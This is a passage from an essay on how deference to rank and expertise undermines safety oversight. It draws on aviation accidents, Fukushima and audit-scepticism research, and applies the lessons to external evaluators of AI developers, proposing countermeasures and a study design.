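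The second criticism is fair. In 1977, a KLM jet began its take-off in Tenerife while another airliner was still on the runway, and 583 people died. The KLM flight engineer had asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain, one of the airline's most senior training pilots, said that it was, and nobody stopped the take-off. The crew was Dutch, and Hofstede gave the Netherlands a score of only 38 for acceptance of unequal power, so the captain's rank and expertise seem to have been enough to keep the crew from challenging him further.

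Korean Air later changed its training and management with help from outside specialists, and had no fatal crash in the 20 years after 1999. South Korea's culture can't have changed nearly as quickly as the airline's safety record. Gladwell used the improvement to argue that people can overcome a cultural habit, while his critics could reasonably say it shows that training was the main problem. The airline changed too many things at once to tell from its record which explanation is right.

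### Fukushima

A similar argument followed the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, when a tsunami disabled the plant's cooling systems. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in the preface to the English edition of its 2012 report that the disaster was "Made in Japan". He blamed national habits including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority.

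The commission's main findings support a more specific explanation than Kurokawa's, although he knew the country and the evidence well. The commission concluded that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, regulators and Tepco, the company that ran the plant. The nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the agency's officials depended on the industry's technical knowledge. Regulators in any country might give way to the industry under those conditions.

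Kurokawa suggested that the result might have been the same with other Japanese people in charge. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture lets individuals avoid responsibility.

The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima and also faced a huge tsunami, but it shut down safely. Its owner, another Japanese company, had built it on higher ground, partly because an engineer called Yanosuke Hirai had insisted on more protection. The two companies shared a national culture, so culture can't by itself explain why only one of them had prepared.

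Cultural advice can still be useful if it describes a behaviour and what to do about it. PASAI, an association of public audit offices in the Pacific, tells auditors in societies with high power distance not to let an official's seniority influence how carefully they examine information. It also passes on a warning that these auditors may follow checklists closely to please their superiors and neglect finding new ways to gather evidence. AI evaluators in any country run the same risk if they treat a questionnaire as complete once every box has an answer.

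### Which countermeasures work

Matching the questioner's rank to the manager's is one of the simplest remedies with experimental support. In Bennett and Hatfield's experiment, participants were more than twice as likely to ask questions face to face when the controller was a near-equal. An evaluation team could send its most experienced member to interview a chief scientist, and let junior evaluators interview engineers of about their own age. IFAC also suggests that a senior colleague accompany a junior one, which seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

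Written questions also help. When participants could email the older controller, 69% asked for more evidence, compared with 35% of those who had to ask in person. But email gives a manager time to consult lawyers and loses the detail of a live conversation. An evaluator could email the awkward question before a meeting and discuss the answer there. The email would also make it obvious if nobody answered.

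Training in scepticism has had mixed results, and ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem. In research covering staff at seven large UK audit firms, the FRC found that most participants had a relatively strong understanding of the need to be sceptical and to challenge management.

Some firms give auditors a questionnaire that measures how sceptical they are, tell them their scores, and prompt low scorers to be more sceptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, tested these parts separately. Receiving scores led people to check more but didn't make their judgements more accurate. The prompt to be more sceptical improved accuracy without adding work. The questionnaire didn't predict who would behave sceptically, so firms would do better to skip it and give everyone the prompt. *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve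 performance on an accounting estimate task* also reports that sceptical wording improved auditors' judgements of management's estimates.

Rewarding scepticism can make auditors less sceptical. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments on rewarding people for reasonable suspicions that took time to investigate and turned up nothing. In the first, 112 practising auditors examined a case containing a warning sign. Those who learned that they had earlier received such a reward were less likely to act on the sign. The reward had surprised them, and they felt they had been lucky and didn't want to rely on being lucky again. In a second experiment, 36 professionals reacted the same way, but 52 accounting students became more likely to follow up. This suggests that the professionals had learned at work to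 expect trouble for being sceptical.

The third experiment tested lasting support with 71 students. Those who were told that their supervisor consistently backed this kind of scepticism were more likely to identify and investigate the warning sign. The experiment would be worth repeating with experienced auditors, whom the single reward had discouraged. Research described by NC State also found that supervisors who had been rewarded for scepticism were more willing to reward it in their own staff, so support from senior staff may spread to those below them.

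Airlines have trained crews to speak up since around 1980, as part of crew resource management. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, and many behaved differently afterwards, but the studies couldn't establish whether it prevented accidents. Kimberly Smith-Jentsch, Salas and David Baker studied assertiveness in 1996 and found that practice with feedback was essential. An evaluator might therefore learn more from an hour rehearsing an interview with a colleague who plays an impatient executive than from an hour's lecture on independence.

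Teams can also appoint someone to challenge the developer, but experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggest that a sincere dissenter prompts more original thinking than an assigned devil's advocate.

Other proposals remain largely untested. The Fed has introduced monthly reports that let bank examiners take their concerns directly to senior supervisors, which could prevent doubts from being dropped at lower levels. An evaluation would first need to check whether examiners use the reports to raise serious concerns they are unsure about, or only ones they can already prove.

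### What is known about AI evaluators

Evidence from audit and aviation gives reason to expect deference among AI evaluators, but no published study seems to have measured it.

Evaluators and developers know each other. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. They read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and an evaluator may hope to work for a developer or may be interviewing a former colleague.

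Financial auditors have similar ties. The Smith School of Business at Queen's University cites findings that social ties with clients can compromise the judgement of audit managers and partners. It also warns that former auditors who join a client can influence the audit. *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action* found that auditors who identified more strongly with a client made less sceptical judgements, and that auditors more committed to their profession were more likely to act on their doubts.

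Few people understand how developers train the most capable models, and many of them learned it by working for a developer. Banning evaluation organisations from hiring former developer employees would deprive them of much of this expertise. A former employee may know which record to request and which answer sounds wrong. An evaluation organisation could keep that person on the team but have someone without the same history conduct the interview and decide whether the answer is good enough.

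The developer's greater knowledge is harder to deal with, because deference to it can look exactly like good judgement from outside. METR dropped its plan to test Anthropic's monitors after consulting the company's researchers, and a reader can't tell whether it examined their advice closely or accepted it because they knew the monitors better. An evaluator that drops a test on a developer's advice could publish the reason and ask an independent specialist whether it is sound.

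METR has also shown that evaluators need not defer to a developer's expertise. It pressed Anthropic for details about training pressure and criticised the design of the company's staff survey. However, the public usually doesn't learn about doubts that evaluators quietly abandon.

Researchers could measure the problem directly by giving evaluators the same slightly vague safety answer, telling half of them that it came from a junior engineer and half that it came from the company's chief scientist, and counting how many in each group ask for evidence. If the effect were as large as the one Bennett and Hatfield found, about 30 evaluators would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 70% to 50% in the share who ask, would take nearly 200, and researchers may not be able to recruit that many experienced evaluators.
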